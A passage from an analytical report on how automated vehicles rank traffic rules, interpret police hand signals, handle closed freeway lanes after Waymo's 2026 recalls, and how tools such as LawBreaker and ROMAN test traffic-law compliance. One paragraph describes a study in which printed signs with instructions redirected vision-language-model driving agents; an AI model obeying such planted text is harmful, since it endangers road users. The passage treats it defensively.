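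Ranking everything would be a heavy task for a regulator, and might require it to settle questions on which the public has no clear view. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, therefore propose that the regulator write a guideline that ranks general concerns, such as avoiding collisions, but leaves some pairs unranked. Software then turns the guideline into a specific ranking for each scene. Manufacturers may add their own priorities where the guideline sets no ranking, but may not override it.

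The study, published in October 2026, treats the scene as a game because the best choice for one vehicle depends on what the others do. The game's solutions are Nash equilibria, combinations of plans in which no participant can do better by changing only its own plan. Lercher and colleagues prove that a manufacturer's additions can remove equilibria from the legal set but can't add an unlawful one. A regulator can therefore rely on this result without knowing a company's private priorities, provided that the company respects the guideline.

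The approach was tested on ships, not cars. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea cover encounters between two vessels, so a third vessel can bring two of the rules into conflict. A ship may have to hold its course for a vessel that is overtaking it and at the same time turn to starboard for one that is crossing its path. The rules put avoiding a collision above both duties but don't rank the two against each other.

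In seven simulated encounters with up to four vessels, the method could trace every violation to a conflicting rule of higher or unranked priority, or to the lack of any available manoeuvre that could have avoided it. It also identified every ship that broke the guideline, using only public information. An investigator would find this much more useful than a weighted sum, which could show only that one total was lower than another.

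Road traffic would be harder to coordinate this way, because the ships exchange proposed plans, which human drivers don't do, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of participants. A city junction can easily have more than four participants. But a guideline doesn't depend on the game, so an automated car could follow one while predicting other road users in the ordinary way.

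For the blocked lane, such a guideline might rank clearance above both the line and long delays, without ranking those two against each other. No manufacturer's cars could then lawfully squeeze past, but one company's cars could wait and another's could cross the line. The regulator would have to accept both, even if a car waited for an hour. If the regulator later decided that cars should cross after 20 seconds, it could add that priority, and software could check whether it contradicted the existing ones. A contradiction would be a circle in which clearance outranked the line, the line outranked delay and delay outranked clearance.

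This division seems better than leaving the whole ranking to manufacturers or expecting a legislature to rank 200 rules. It works only if manufacturers disclose the priorities they add, because otherwise the public learns about them from incidents, as it did with the school buses.

### Whether one order can suit every scene

A lawyer can read a single ranking that covers all scenes, a regulator can approve it, and two vehicles with the same software will make the same choice in the same situation. But such a ranking can easily fail, as in the case of the blocked lane. Letting the vehicle cross a line after 20 seconds is sensible behind a broken-down car but dangerous in a queue at a level crossing.

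One answer is to use a different order for each type of scene, as the results in *ScenicRules* might suggest. Another is to keep one order and write the context into the rules. The delay rule would then count only time spent behind an obstruction, not time spent in a queue, at a red light or behind a school bus. In simple cases, both give the same behaviour. The second is easier to review because the reader can see in one place when each rule applies. It also matches the way traffic law is written, with general rules and exceptions.

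But Halder and colleagues consider it cumbersome and often intractable to list every combination in which rules might conflict. This is the main reason for ranking rules. A practical design would therefore include explicit exceptions for common conflicts, such as those involving broken-down vehicles, and rely on the general order for conflicts that nobody foresaw. Whenever the vehicle relies on that order, it should record which rule it broke and which rule it was protecting. If the same pair keeps appearing in the records, it probably needs its own exception.

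## Officers' signals, closed lanes and emergency scenes

Engineers rank the rules before the vehicle sets off, but a police officer in a junction can override that ranking with an arm signal. Road workers can close a lane overnight with cones, and a fire crew can close a street before any signs are up. In 2026 such situations led to three Waymo recalls and the company's removal from California's freeways.

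### The officer comes first

Article 6 of the Vienna Convention requires road users to promptly obey the instructions of authorized officials directing traffic. These instructions take precedence over signs, traffic lights, road markings and traffic regulations. The officials must be easy to identify at a distance, day and night.

The article also recommends meanings for a few signals. A raised arm means everyone must stop, except drivers who can no longer stop safely and those already in the junction. An outstretched arm means traffic that would cut across its direction must stop. The official may then lower the arm, and the order still applies.

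Section 36 of the German regulations gives police officers' signals and directions priority over all other orders and rules, but road users keep their duty of care. A driver who hits a pedestrian while following an officer's signal cannot simply blame the officer. At a junction, a stop signal stays in force as long as the officer keeps waving traffic through in the same direction or just holds the same stance.

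California spreads the rule over several sections of its Vehicle Code. A driver must obey a traffic light unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. It is an offence to wilfully disobey a lawful direction from a uniformed peace officer carrying out duties under the code. Other sections cover road workers who control traffic around their work, and people appointed by a local authority to regulate traffic, if they wear its official insignia.

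In principle, each rule needs only one more exception, "unless an officer directs otherwise", which is the form Prakken used for the Dutch duty to keep right. The hard part is deciding when that predicate is true, and the Munich junction encoding omits the predicate.

### What the vehicle has to settle

| To settle | What the sensors can offer | If the vehicle gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person authorized? | uniform, vest, sign paddle, patrol car, position in the road | it obeys a passer-by or ignores an officer |
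| Is the signal meant for this vehicle? | direction of body, arm and face; which other drivers react | it moves when the officer has called another lane |
| What does the signal mean? | arm movement, torch, whistle, voice | it goes on "stop" or stays put on "go" |
| How long does it last? | the next signal, the officer walking away | it sets off too early or never |
| Which rules does it suspend? | where the officer is pointing, what blocks the road | it breaks a rule that nobody lifted, or keeps one and blocks the road |

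An ADS cannot always tell from a person's appearance whether they have the authority to direct traffic. Anyone can buy a high-visibility vest, and a steward waving cars into a stadium car park may look just like a road worker with legal power to stop traffic. The ADS needs other evidence, such as a patrol car with its lights on or a row of cones that fits the person's apparent role.

Geometry helps with the second question because the Convention defines the outstretched-arm signal by the arm's direction, which software can compare with the vehicle's direction of approach. It helps much less when an officer beckons one lane forward and stops the next with a glance.

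When an officer waves a car on, the software should lift only the rules that would prevent the movement the officer is asking for, not the whole rule set. A wave through a red light suspends the light and the stop line. If the officer is sending traffic round a crash, it may also suspend a solid line or a one-way sign. It doesn't suspend the duty to avoid a pedestrian who steps out, as the German text makes clear.

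Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, asks what happens if an officer's detour leads onto a highway where the robotaxi may not drive. This has been possible for Waymo in California since November. An officer's direction overrides the traffic rules, but it is not clear that it also overrides a restriction the state has placed on the manufacturer's permit. The vehicle would do best to pull over before the ramp and let the company's staff talk to the officer.

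### How well software reads gestures

Most research on officers' gestures uses the positions of the body's joints. One network finds the shoulders, elbows and wrists in each video frame, and another classifies their movement over time. *Visual Recognition of Traffic Police Gestures with Convolutional Pose Machine and Handcrafted Features* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a system. The paper reports an accuracy of about 91% on the eight standard gestures of the Chinese traffic police, which include stop, go straight, turn left and pull over.

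At that accuracy, a fleet that acts on one gesture from each of 100 traffic officers a day would misread about nine. The average also combines mistakes with different consequences. Reading "go" as "stop" delays the vehicle, while the opposite mistake can send it into cross traffic, so a manufacturer should report the two separately.

Chinese officers have a fixed set of gestures to follow. *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, introduced a dataset of 250 sequences, each lasting 16 to 90 seconds, in which several actors direct traffic. The data consist of three-dimensional body skeletons, and the software must classify the gesture at every time step. Continuous classification suits a planner that must make a new decision ten times a second, often before a gesture has ended. However, the actors knew they were being recorded,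 so they probably signalled more clearly than a tired officer would in the rain.

Vision-language models, which can describe what an image or video shows, might in principle be able to interpret improvised signals. In 2025, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer tested how well several of these models, without training for the task, could sort gestures into classes such as "stop", "reverse" and "hail". Some gestures were acted and others were recorded in real traffic. The models' F1 scores, which account for both missed gestures and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. Classification based on descriptions written by experts scored only 0.70, which suggests that many gestures are ambiguous even when described well. Newer models may well score higher.

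None of these studies measures what a driverless taxi does at a junction. A commercial ADS has better sensors and far more data than the systems they tested, and it can also watch what other drivers do. But it has to handle more, including deciding who is an officer, which a dataset containing only officers can't test.

### Asking a person

When the ADS's confidence is low, it can send a query to remote staff. US senator Markey, who questioned seven companies about this practice in February, accepts that it may be a useful safeguard (Markey, 2026). But the companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, and they differed in where the staff work, what qualifications they need and how much delay the connection may have.

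Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether an ADS interprets officers' signals well or often relies on remote agents to interpret them. Delay also matters, because an officer who has waved twice at a motionless car may well give up and wave on someone else, and the agent's answer then refers to a signal that no longer applies. The agent in Michigan who misjudged the Austin school bus had a fairly simple question to answer. Working out what an officer wants is harder, and a still image may not show it.

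Requests for help from staff can also arrive all at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's vehicles could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent staff a request for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo said its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

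If 100 vehicles request remote assistance within the same minute and each answer takes 20 seconds, ten agents need more than three minutes to clear the queue. Officers are likely to be directing traffic during such an outage, so remote assistance is slowest when the vehicles need it most.

California's new regulations set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote assistants and for remote drivers, who control the vehicle themselves. These requirements should make wrong answers rarer, but they don't ensure that enough people are on duty in a power cut.

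### Construction zones, April to June 2026

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first construction-zone recall. In Phoenix, one vehicle on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past freeway ramp closure signs and entered construction zones. Waymo's field safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company introduced measures to improve the fleet's awareness of closures.

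On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. According to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, the company said neither group of events had led to reported collisions or injuries.

The two groups had different causes. In Phoenix, the vehicles did not recognise the signs. These closures were planned, so the vehicles could have avoided the ramps without reading the signs if they had been given the locations and times in advance. In the Bay Area, Waymo says the ADS failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo doesn't specify how many of the seven vehicles had each problem, or what the other hazards were.

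The second cause resembles the school bus defect, in which a sensible aim outranked a duty that should have come first. Suppose a car ahead brakes sharply beside an empty lane closed off by cones. A planner that ranks distance from other vehicles above staying out of a closed lane will steer between the cones. The lane looks safe because it has no vehicles in it, but workers may be further along.

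This also shows a limit of ranking clearance first, as in the blocked-lane example. The ranking should cover clearance from a worker who is still out of sight as well as from a braking car, but only the car appears in the sensor data. An automated vehicle should treat a closed lane as a place where people may be standing, even when it looks empty.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 8 June. It covered all 3,871 vehicles with the company's fifth-generation ADS that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the regulator's acknowledgement, dates Waymo's report to 12 June. In the version dated 17 June, the remedy was still a plan. According to the amended version of 2 July, Waymo started to update the software on 16 June, began to return to freeways on the 25th and finished on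 the 29th.

As a remedy, Waymo updated its software to recognise freeway construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. If the software detects that the vehicle may already be inside a zone, it slows the vehicle down, which limits the harm when the other improvements fail. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures earlier and to let remote assistance do more for a vehicle that has entered a zone.

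### The regulator's warning in July

On 8 July NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called this a functional insufficiency, which is safety engineers' term for a design that falls short even though nothing has broken. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". That is a fair point for anyone running thousands of taxis in large cities, where fire engines go out every day.

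Fire crews had complained about driverless cars for years. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke a window of a driverless Cruise car to stop it from driving over their hoses. Cruise, a General Motors company, has since given up its robotaxi business. California law forbids driving over an unprotected fire hose, but a planner that detects only an object a few centimetres high may treat the hose as safe to cross.

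The letter names no company and gives no count, so an outsider can't check the pattern or see which companies contributed most to it. It also sets no technical requirement. NHTSA told developers to put resources into the problem immediately, promised to schedule meetings with them by the end of July, and said it would continue to use its enforcement powers. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, NHTSA's announcement of the letter, adds that the agency has begun drafting its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017, along with performance standards, which federal law requires to be objective. An objective standard for obeying an officer will be hard to write because someone must decide which gestures count.

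### A police traffic break and eleven closed lanes

California police sometimes create a gap in freeway traffic so that someone can clear debris or deal with a crash. In this "traffic break", as Hogan describes it, one or more patrol cars join the road with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes, and everyone behind them slows down. Drivers have to understand the instruction from the patrol cars' movement, because there are no signs or hand signals.

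On 6 November the highway patrol was holding traffic on Interstate 280, south of San Francisco, when a Waymo vehicle reached the stopped line. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the vehicle edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated until one of them swerved into the gap. The Waymo then returned to the line. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the event, so the officers had to improvise the block.

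The usual rules for emergency vehicles are of little use in a traffic break. A driver in California must normally pull over to the right and stop to let an approaching emergency vehicle pass, but here the patrol car is already in front and the officer wants everyone to stay behind it. A planner that detects only slow vehicles and an open gap will try to overtake, much as it might mistake a queue for a row of broken-down cars.

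The press accounts differ on when the traffic break happened. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts it one day after three Waymo taxis drove into a construction zone. He also cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. If those last three events are the ones he means, the traffic break was on 10 November. Potter's date of 6 November is more likely to be right, because he also gives the weekday, Friday, and it matches the date.

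| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | eight entries into closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | police traffic break on Interstate 280; on the same day Waymo completes a software update for manual traffic control |
| 9 November | three more entries into closed lanes |
| 17 November | news of California's freeway ban |
| 18 November | Waymo stops freeway driving throughout the United States |
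| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

Eleven entries in 40 days is hardly better than the thirteen that Waymo listed for the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The comparison is rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, mentioned "other events" without listing them, and was running a larger fleet by the autumn. Only a rate per freeway mile would show whether the June remedy helped. But every vehicle that could drive without a person had that remedy by the end of June, so it did not solve the problem.

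### California's ban and the November recalls

The California DMV acted because of the repeated entries. Rivers quotes its spokesperson on "recurring incursions" into active construction zones where workers and equipment were present. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* gives the same reason in its headline. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a register of incidents, adds that the department pointed to the traffic break and to three vehicles that had entered zones near Burlingame on separate occasions.

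Kelety reported the ban on 17 November. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story of 20 November in Claims Journal, reports that it took effect "last week", which would be a few days before 17 November. The ban covers only freeways, so Waymo's taxis still run on California's city streets.

The ban seems proportionate. A worker behind a line of cones relies on drivers staying out and has little time to react to a car at freeway speed. Waymo reported no collisions in these events, which is somewhat reassuring, but there were too few events to show that the risk was low. The only effect of the ban on passengers is a slower journey.

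Waymo filed both recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day. The closed-lane recall, number 26E086, had no software remedy at first, and Waymo's vehicles stayed off freeways while the company worked on one. The other recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Waymo had finished the software update for that recall 13 days before filing.

Reports also differ on how many vehicles the November recalls cover. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently for each recall, including both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record notes one press report that gives 3,871, probably copied from the June recall, which had the same number. The larger figure also makes more sense for manual traffic control, because vehicles that never use freeways still meet officers at junctions.

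### The officer behind the lorry

The manual-control recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo vehicle had followed an officer's directions, and then the officer was temporarily hidden from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Together, the two accounts suggest that the vehicle stopped as directed and set off again once it could no longer see the officer. Waymo's statement that nobody reported a collision or injury applies only to the closed-lane events.

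A small difference in a formula can produce this behaviour. Suppose an engineer writes the rule like this:

G (officer_visible ∧ officer_signals_stop → stopped)

The formula requires the vehicle to be stationary whenever it can see an officer signalling stop. If a lorry passes between them, "officer_visible" becomes false. The formula then no longer requires the vehicle to stop, and the vehicle goes back to obeying the traffic light, which may be green. A lorry 16 m long, moving at 5 m/s, hides the officer for about three seconds, or roughly thirty planning cycles. The vehicle could start moving in any of them.

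The operator "until" avoids the problem:

G (officer_signals_stop → (stopped U (officer_signals_go ∨ control_ends)))

Now the vehicle stores the order and waits for a new signal or for the officer to finish directing traffic, even if a lorry blocks its view. This is also closer to German law, under which an officer's stop signal holds while the officer keeps the same stance, so losing sight of the officer does not end it. Waymo has not published the faulty logic, so the first formula only illustrates how such a defect can arise.

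A vehicle that stores the officer's order must also determine when it no longer applies. If the officer drives off in a patrol car while a bus blocks the view, "control_ends" may never become true. A timer alone would be a poor solution, since officers sometimes hold traffic for minutes. It would be better to check that the officer has not reappeared after the view has cleared and that traffic from every side is obeying the lights again. Without that evidence, the vehicle should request remote assistance before it moves.

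Other drivers' reactions are useful but imperfect evidence of whom an officer is signaling. If the car in front goes when the officer waves, the signal was probably meant for that lane, but it may have been meant for that car alone.

### Phone lines and electronic fences

Some of these events might have ended sooner if the people on the scene could have reached the company. The California DMV's April regulations require manufacturers to provide a two-way communication link for first responders and to answer within 30 seconds. Manufacturers must also give first responders access to a manual override system and make yearly updates to their plans for working with them. Some provisions took effect at once, while others were to follow over several months.

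Thirty seconds is a long wait for a firefighter whose hose is in the vehicle's path, even if it is fast for a call centre. The link is most useful when a vehicle has already stopped in the wrong place. It would have helped little on Interstate 280, where the officers were driving and had only seconds to keep the car back.

Local emergency officials can also send manufacturers a geofence, a digital boundary around an area that their vehicles must stay out of. The manufacturer has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave the area. None of its other vehicles may enter until the incident is over, and the state can restrict or suspend the company's permit if any do.

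A vehicle at 50 km/h covers nearly 1.7 km in two minutes, so some vehicles will reach the scene before they receive the instruction. The geofence works well for a large fire that lasts for hours, but much less well for a crash in its first minutes. It also suits a fixed area better than a traffic break, which moves along the freeway with the patrol cars.

If fire engines have blocked the only way out, a vehicle that tries to obey the order to leave will turn around among the hoses. An officer may also be telling the vehicle to stay where it is. In that case the officer's instruction should override the boundary on the map, because the officer can see the vehicle and whoever drew the boundary probably can't. Manufacturers should agree on this rule with the emergency services in advance.

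### Digital closures and traffic orders

Machine-readable data can warn a vehicle of a planned closure long before its sensors detect a cone. In the United States, many road authorities publish work zone data in a shared format called the Work Zone Data Exchange. Each entry gives the location, the start and end times and the status of each lane, and may also indicate whether workers are present and whether someone has verified the start of the work. The EU requires public authorities and others that hold digital real-time data on road works and closures to make it available through national access points.

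In Britain, a traffic regulation order is the legal instrument that imposes a local speed limit, a turn ban or a temporary closure. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government require authorities to supply these orders digitally, which would give an ADS the rule itself as well as the sign that announces it.

The Phoenix entries are the best argument for such data because the closures were planned. But crews start late, finish early or close the left lane instead of the planned right lane. A vehicle that relied only on the data would drive into a work zone that started an hour early.

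Engineers can limit that risk by treating a database entry as sufficient reason to avoid a lane, but never treating a missing entry as evidence that a coned-off lane is open. The vehicle will then make some unnecessary detours around work that has already finished. The same principle applies to signs and cones, so the vehicle treats a lane as closed if any source indicates a closure. Such a planner would have stayed out of the Bay Area lanes if it had recognized even a few of the cones as marking a closure.

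None of this covers unplanned events. A vehicle may reach a traffic break or a burning car before anyone has entered the event in a database.

### False and unauthorized directions

Hogan also asks what happens if the person waving the car through a red light isn't a police officer. The person could be a prankster, a stadium steward or a bystander who has stopped to help after a crash. In most places a bystander has no legal power to direct traffic, but it would be foolish to ignore one who is waving cars away from a collapsed bridge.

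The ADS needs much stronger evidence of a person's authority to obey a signal to go through a red light than to obey a signal to stop. Stopping is usually lawful and does little harm, whoever gives the signal, but going through a red light is illegal unless someone with authority has ordered it.

This policy has a weakness too, because it lets anyone stop the vehicle. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo taxi and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. A stop signal from someone without visible authority should therefore keep the vehicle stopped only until remote assistance has looked at the scene.

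Written commands are a further risk for an ADS that uses a vision-language model. *CHAI* (2025) showed that a printed sign with a suitable instruction could redirect simulated vehicles controlled by such models. A model that treats any text it reads as an instruction might obey a cardboard sign telling cars to proceed through a crosswalk, which a human driver would dismiss. The software should therefore accept orders only from recognised signs and people, and check the resulting trajectory against the encoded rules.

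Electronic orders also need protection against forgery, because a fake geofence could clear every robotaxi from a district or strand passengers outside it. The manufacturer has to verify the sender and still meet the two-minute deadline.

### When the vehicle cannot tell

How sure the vehicle must be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that an authorized person is really telling it to go. If it goes wrongly, the cost is C, and if it waits wrongly, the cost is W. Going is the better choice only if

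p > C / (C + W)

If entering the junction by mistake is 99 times as bad as waiting by mistake, the car should enter only when the probability that the officer is signalling it to go exceeds 0.99. A system that reads gestures correctly 91% of the time usually cannot be that sure after a single wave, so it has to wait for the officer to repeat the signal or for other evidence, such as the cars beside it moving off.

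If an ambulance stuck behind the vehicle makes waiting ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.91. The right amount of caution therefore depends on the scene, and a fixed rule of "if unsure, stop" will sometimes block the people the officer is trying to let through, as NHTSA complained in July. The vehicle should use this comparison only to interpret the signal, never to decide whether to drive at a person.

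Whether the vehicle should wait for help where it is depends on its location. It can nearly always stay behind a junction's stop line for a short time while it asks for help. It should not wait in the middle of the junction, and both the Convention and the German rules let traffic already there clear it. If the vehicle is outside a fire station or beside a hydrant, it should move out of the way before it waits, provided it can do so without crossing a hose or a cone.

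On a freeway, a sudden stop can cause a crash. A vehicle that finds cones on both sides, or patrol cars weaving ahead to slow traffic (a traffic break), should slow down with the surrounding traffic, leave a long gap and avoid passing any vehicle with flashing lights until it knows how to proceed. Most human drivers do roughly the same in their first traffic break.

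## Testing whether a vehicle obeys traffic law

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had updated all its driverless freeway vehicles to recognise closed lanes better, but that autumn they drove into eleven more closed lanes. Good tests can expose a weak fix before release. Most of these tests run in a simulator, where engineers can stage a thousand closed lanes and replay each one exactly.

### The test procedure

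1. Choose the rules that apply in the operational design domain, and write each one as a formula with its exceptions.
2. Generate scenes that put those rules under strain. A light that has been red for a minute tests very little, but one that turns yellow when the car is 40 m away forces a decision.
3. Run the driving software in each scene and record what the vehicle does.
4. Score each recording with a monitor, which computes the robustness of every formula.
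5. Repeat the tests after every software change.

As with the test scenes for translated rules, the monitor's formulas should come from someone who did not write the planner's.

Developers need to rerun old tests because a change in one part of the software can cause a violation in another. Waymo's school bus defect, for example, surfaced only after a change to the prediction stage. Testing the new software on a stored set of school bus scenes might have revealed the defect before release, but only if the set included the kind of scene in which the new predictions went wrong.

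Testers turn each known failure into a family of similar scenes, but a new scene can produce a failure with a different cause. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) started from a simulated collision with a road user in the vehicle's path. A language model given only the fact that the failure was a collision produced a variant in which the software ran a red light, which is a different defect. The paper's method first describes how the failure came about, then varies the weather, routes and positions. The share of variants that preserved the original cause was 6.7 percentage points higher than with the simpler approach, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 10.6 points when borderline cases were counted. A person still has to review the variants.

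### LawBreaker

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) was the first tool designed to find breaches of a traffic code. It encoded Chinese traffic law in a formal language and searched for simulated scenes in which Baidu's Apollo software broke that law. The same group later built REDriver.

Their language builds on signal temporal logic and describes the scene from the driver's point of view. The term "trafficLightAhead", for example, means whichever light the vehicle is facing, so one formula works at every junction on every map. Of 60 relevant rules, they could express 57 but test only 24, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked features such as railway crossings. They could not test any of the 12 motorway rules.

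A driver can break most rules in more than one way, and LawBreaker works them out from each rule's formula. Under its version of the yellow-light rule, a car that has reached the stop line should continue, and a car just before the line should stop. The tool therefore searches separately for cars that hesitate and cars that rush. In one scene it found, Apollo reached the line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and crossed on red.

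Apollo broke 14 of the 24 rules, and 173 of the test scenes also ended in an accident. Version 5.0 had 77 of these accidents and version 6.0 had 96. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer version's deep learning model, which drove more aggressively. Apollo received perfect information about its surroundings, so the tests did not cover perception errors.

Some of the violations depend on how the researchers encoded the law. The formula for a yellow light requires a car up to 3.5 m before the line to stop within three seconds. A car 3 m away at 30 km/h needs more than 4 m to stop, even braking at 8 m/s², so it would stop past the line. If it drives on, the monitor records a violation.

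The encoding of the green-light rule, one of the 14 broken rules, turns a permission into a duty. The Chinese text allows vehicles to pass on green, but the formula requires them to start moving within two seconds if nobody else has priority. A car that sits at a green light may break some other rule, but it doesn't break the green-light rule as written.

### How robustness guides the search

Random testing treats all lawful runs alike. Suppose a car approaches a junction at 50 km/h, the yellow phase lasts three seconds, and faulty software brakes only if the car is more than 44 m from the stop line when the yellow phase starts. The car covers just under 42 m in three seconds, so it runs the red light only if it is between 42 and 44 m from the line at that moment. If testers pick distances at random between 0 and 100 m, about one test in forty will reveal the fault.

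Robustness measures how close each lawful run came to a violation. If the light changes when the car is 14 m away, the car crosses two seconds before red, but at 28 m it crosses only one second before. Because the margin shrinks as the distance grows, the search tries longer distances and reaches the faulty range after a few runs.

LawBreaker searches for violations with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It starts with 20 random scenes, keeps those closest to a violation, then combines them and changes positions, speeds or the weather. After 20 rounds it has run 420 tests.

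Sun and colleagues compared the guided search with 420 random tests on three types of road scene and two versions of Apollo, and measured a modest gain. Out of 82 possible ways to break the rules, the guided search found 23 on average and random testing found 20. Some violations were presumably easy enough for random tests to trigger too. Guidance also fails when a condition is simply true or false, such as whether a police officer is present, because the search can't approach it gradually, as it can when it moves a car closer to a stop line.

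### What later tools found

*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SLaFE, a tool that measures how close a car is to breaking a traffic law by calculating how much of the area the car could reach is legally off-limits. SLaFE then adds or moves other vehicles to block the lawful paths. It also reuses promising scenes across similar rules, so a scene with a pedestrian on a crosswalk can help the search for other crosswalk violations. It needed 5.5 simulations per rule with this reuse and 11.7 without it.

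SLaFE made Apollo 7.0 break all ten Chinese and American traffic rules tested, in a total of 51 minutes. VioHawk, the best rival tool, found nine violations in 81 minutes, and LawBreaker found two.

In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to write scenes likely to produce serious violations, with robustness as its reward. A language model weighted each violation by its severity and frequency, and a team that included a senior traffic police officer reviewed the weights. Apollo 8.0 broke all 81 clauses of Chinese traffic law they tested and committed 22 violations in the worst scene.

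| Tool | Software tested | Rules tested | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBreaker, 2022 | Apollo 5.0 and 6.0 | 24 | 14 |
| ROMAN, February 2026 | Apollo 8.0 | 81 clauses | 81 |
| SLaFE, October 2026 | Apollo 7.0 | 10 | 10 |

The rising share of broken rules does not mean that Apollo got worse, because the tools, rules and simulators also changed. ROMAN's lead over LawBreaker should be read with some caution, since ROMAN learned from 12,800 scenes that LawBreaker had generated. ROMAN also uses a LawBreaker formula that treats permission to turn right on red as a duty, so a car that lawfully waits for green would break the formula.

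Comparing the tools still shows that a search can miss violations. At junctions of two-way roads, LawBreaker found no violation of eight clauses, including the ban on entering a congested junction, but ROMAN made the same version of Apollo break all eight. A manufacturer whose search finds no violations therefore has not shown that there are none.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests automated vehicles in scenes where several of them meet. It reports clearly more speeding and red-light violations in Apollo than an older tool, DoppelTest, had found, and slightly more stop-sign violations.

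These tools don't measure how often a vehicle breaks the law on real roads, because they search for the worst scenes. Researchers use Apollo because anyone can download it, so the results are also weak evidence about commercial fleets. Companies may find such searches hard to adopt. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) found a similar tool promising, but many of their test scenes were recordings that they could not freely change.

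### What a benchmark score leaves out

Developers of learned planners usually report one score on a standard set of scenes. One current benchmark, NAVSIM, takes the planner's four-second trajectory, simulates a car following it, and compares the result with the map and the surrounding traffic. Version 2 added checks for red lights and wrong-way driving. *FPD-Drive* (2026), which describes a planner tested on it, gives the formula:

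score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The first four terms are multipliers, so a zero in any of them makes the scene's score zero. They check for collisions that are the car's fault (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving against traffic (DDC) and running a red light (TLC). The others reward progress (EP), time to a possible collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two kinds of smoothness (HC and EC).

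The formula has no term for speed limits, stop signs or right of way, so breaking those rules lowers the score only if it also affects something the formula does include, such as the risk of a collision. Four seconds is also too short to test whether a car stays stopped for a school bus until its signals turn off.

The thresholds for driving in an oncoming lane are lenient at low speed. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), a car keeps its full score if it travels less than 2 m in an oncoming lane within one second, loses half for 2 to 6 m, and loses all of it for more than 6 m. A car driving on the wrong side of the road at 6 km/h covers 1.7 m in a second, so it keeps its full score.

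NAVSIM also cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording scored zero on the same check. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that this reduces false penalties. For example, if the human crossed the centre line to pass a broken-down lorry, the planner may do so too. But NAVSIM doesn't check whether the human acted lawfully, so if the recorded driver ran a red light, the planner can run it without losing points.

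Averaging scores across scenes hides rare violations. Running a red light in 1% of scenes lowers a planner's score by at most one point out of 100, and the planner can regain that point by passing one of the smoothness checks in another 8% of scenes. A developer who reports compliance should therefore publish the number of violations of each rule alongside the total score.

TrafficSignBench counts violations directly, but each scene tests mainly one rule. It can therefore miss the kind of failure that Ma and colleagues found when several rules apply at once.

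Even a direct count needs a margin of error. The retrained planner broke the sign's rule in 198 of 5,800 tests, or 3.4%. If the tests were independent, the 95% interval would be 2.9 to 3.9%. But Smirnova and colleagues made ten variants of each of 580 road layouts, and a planner that fails on one variant may well fail on the others. If all ten variants of a layout always gave the same result, the interval would widen to about 1.9 to 4.9%.

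The test with and without sign information gives a much higher rate. With the signs visible, the same planner broke the rule in 9.7% of the 580 tests. Chance is unlikely to explain such a gap, so the two counts probably use different definitions of a violation. Benchmark developers should publish their definition along with the rate.

### Tickets, notices and complaints

Parking tickets make up the largest public count of violations by driverless cars. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, reports that Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. That is about 11 a week in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 146 in 2026.

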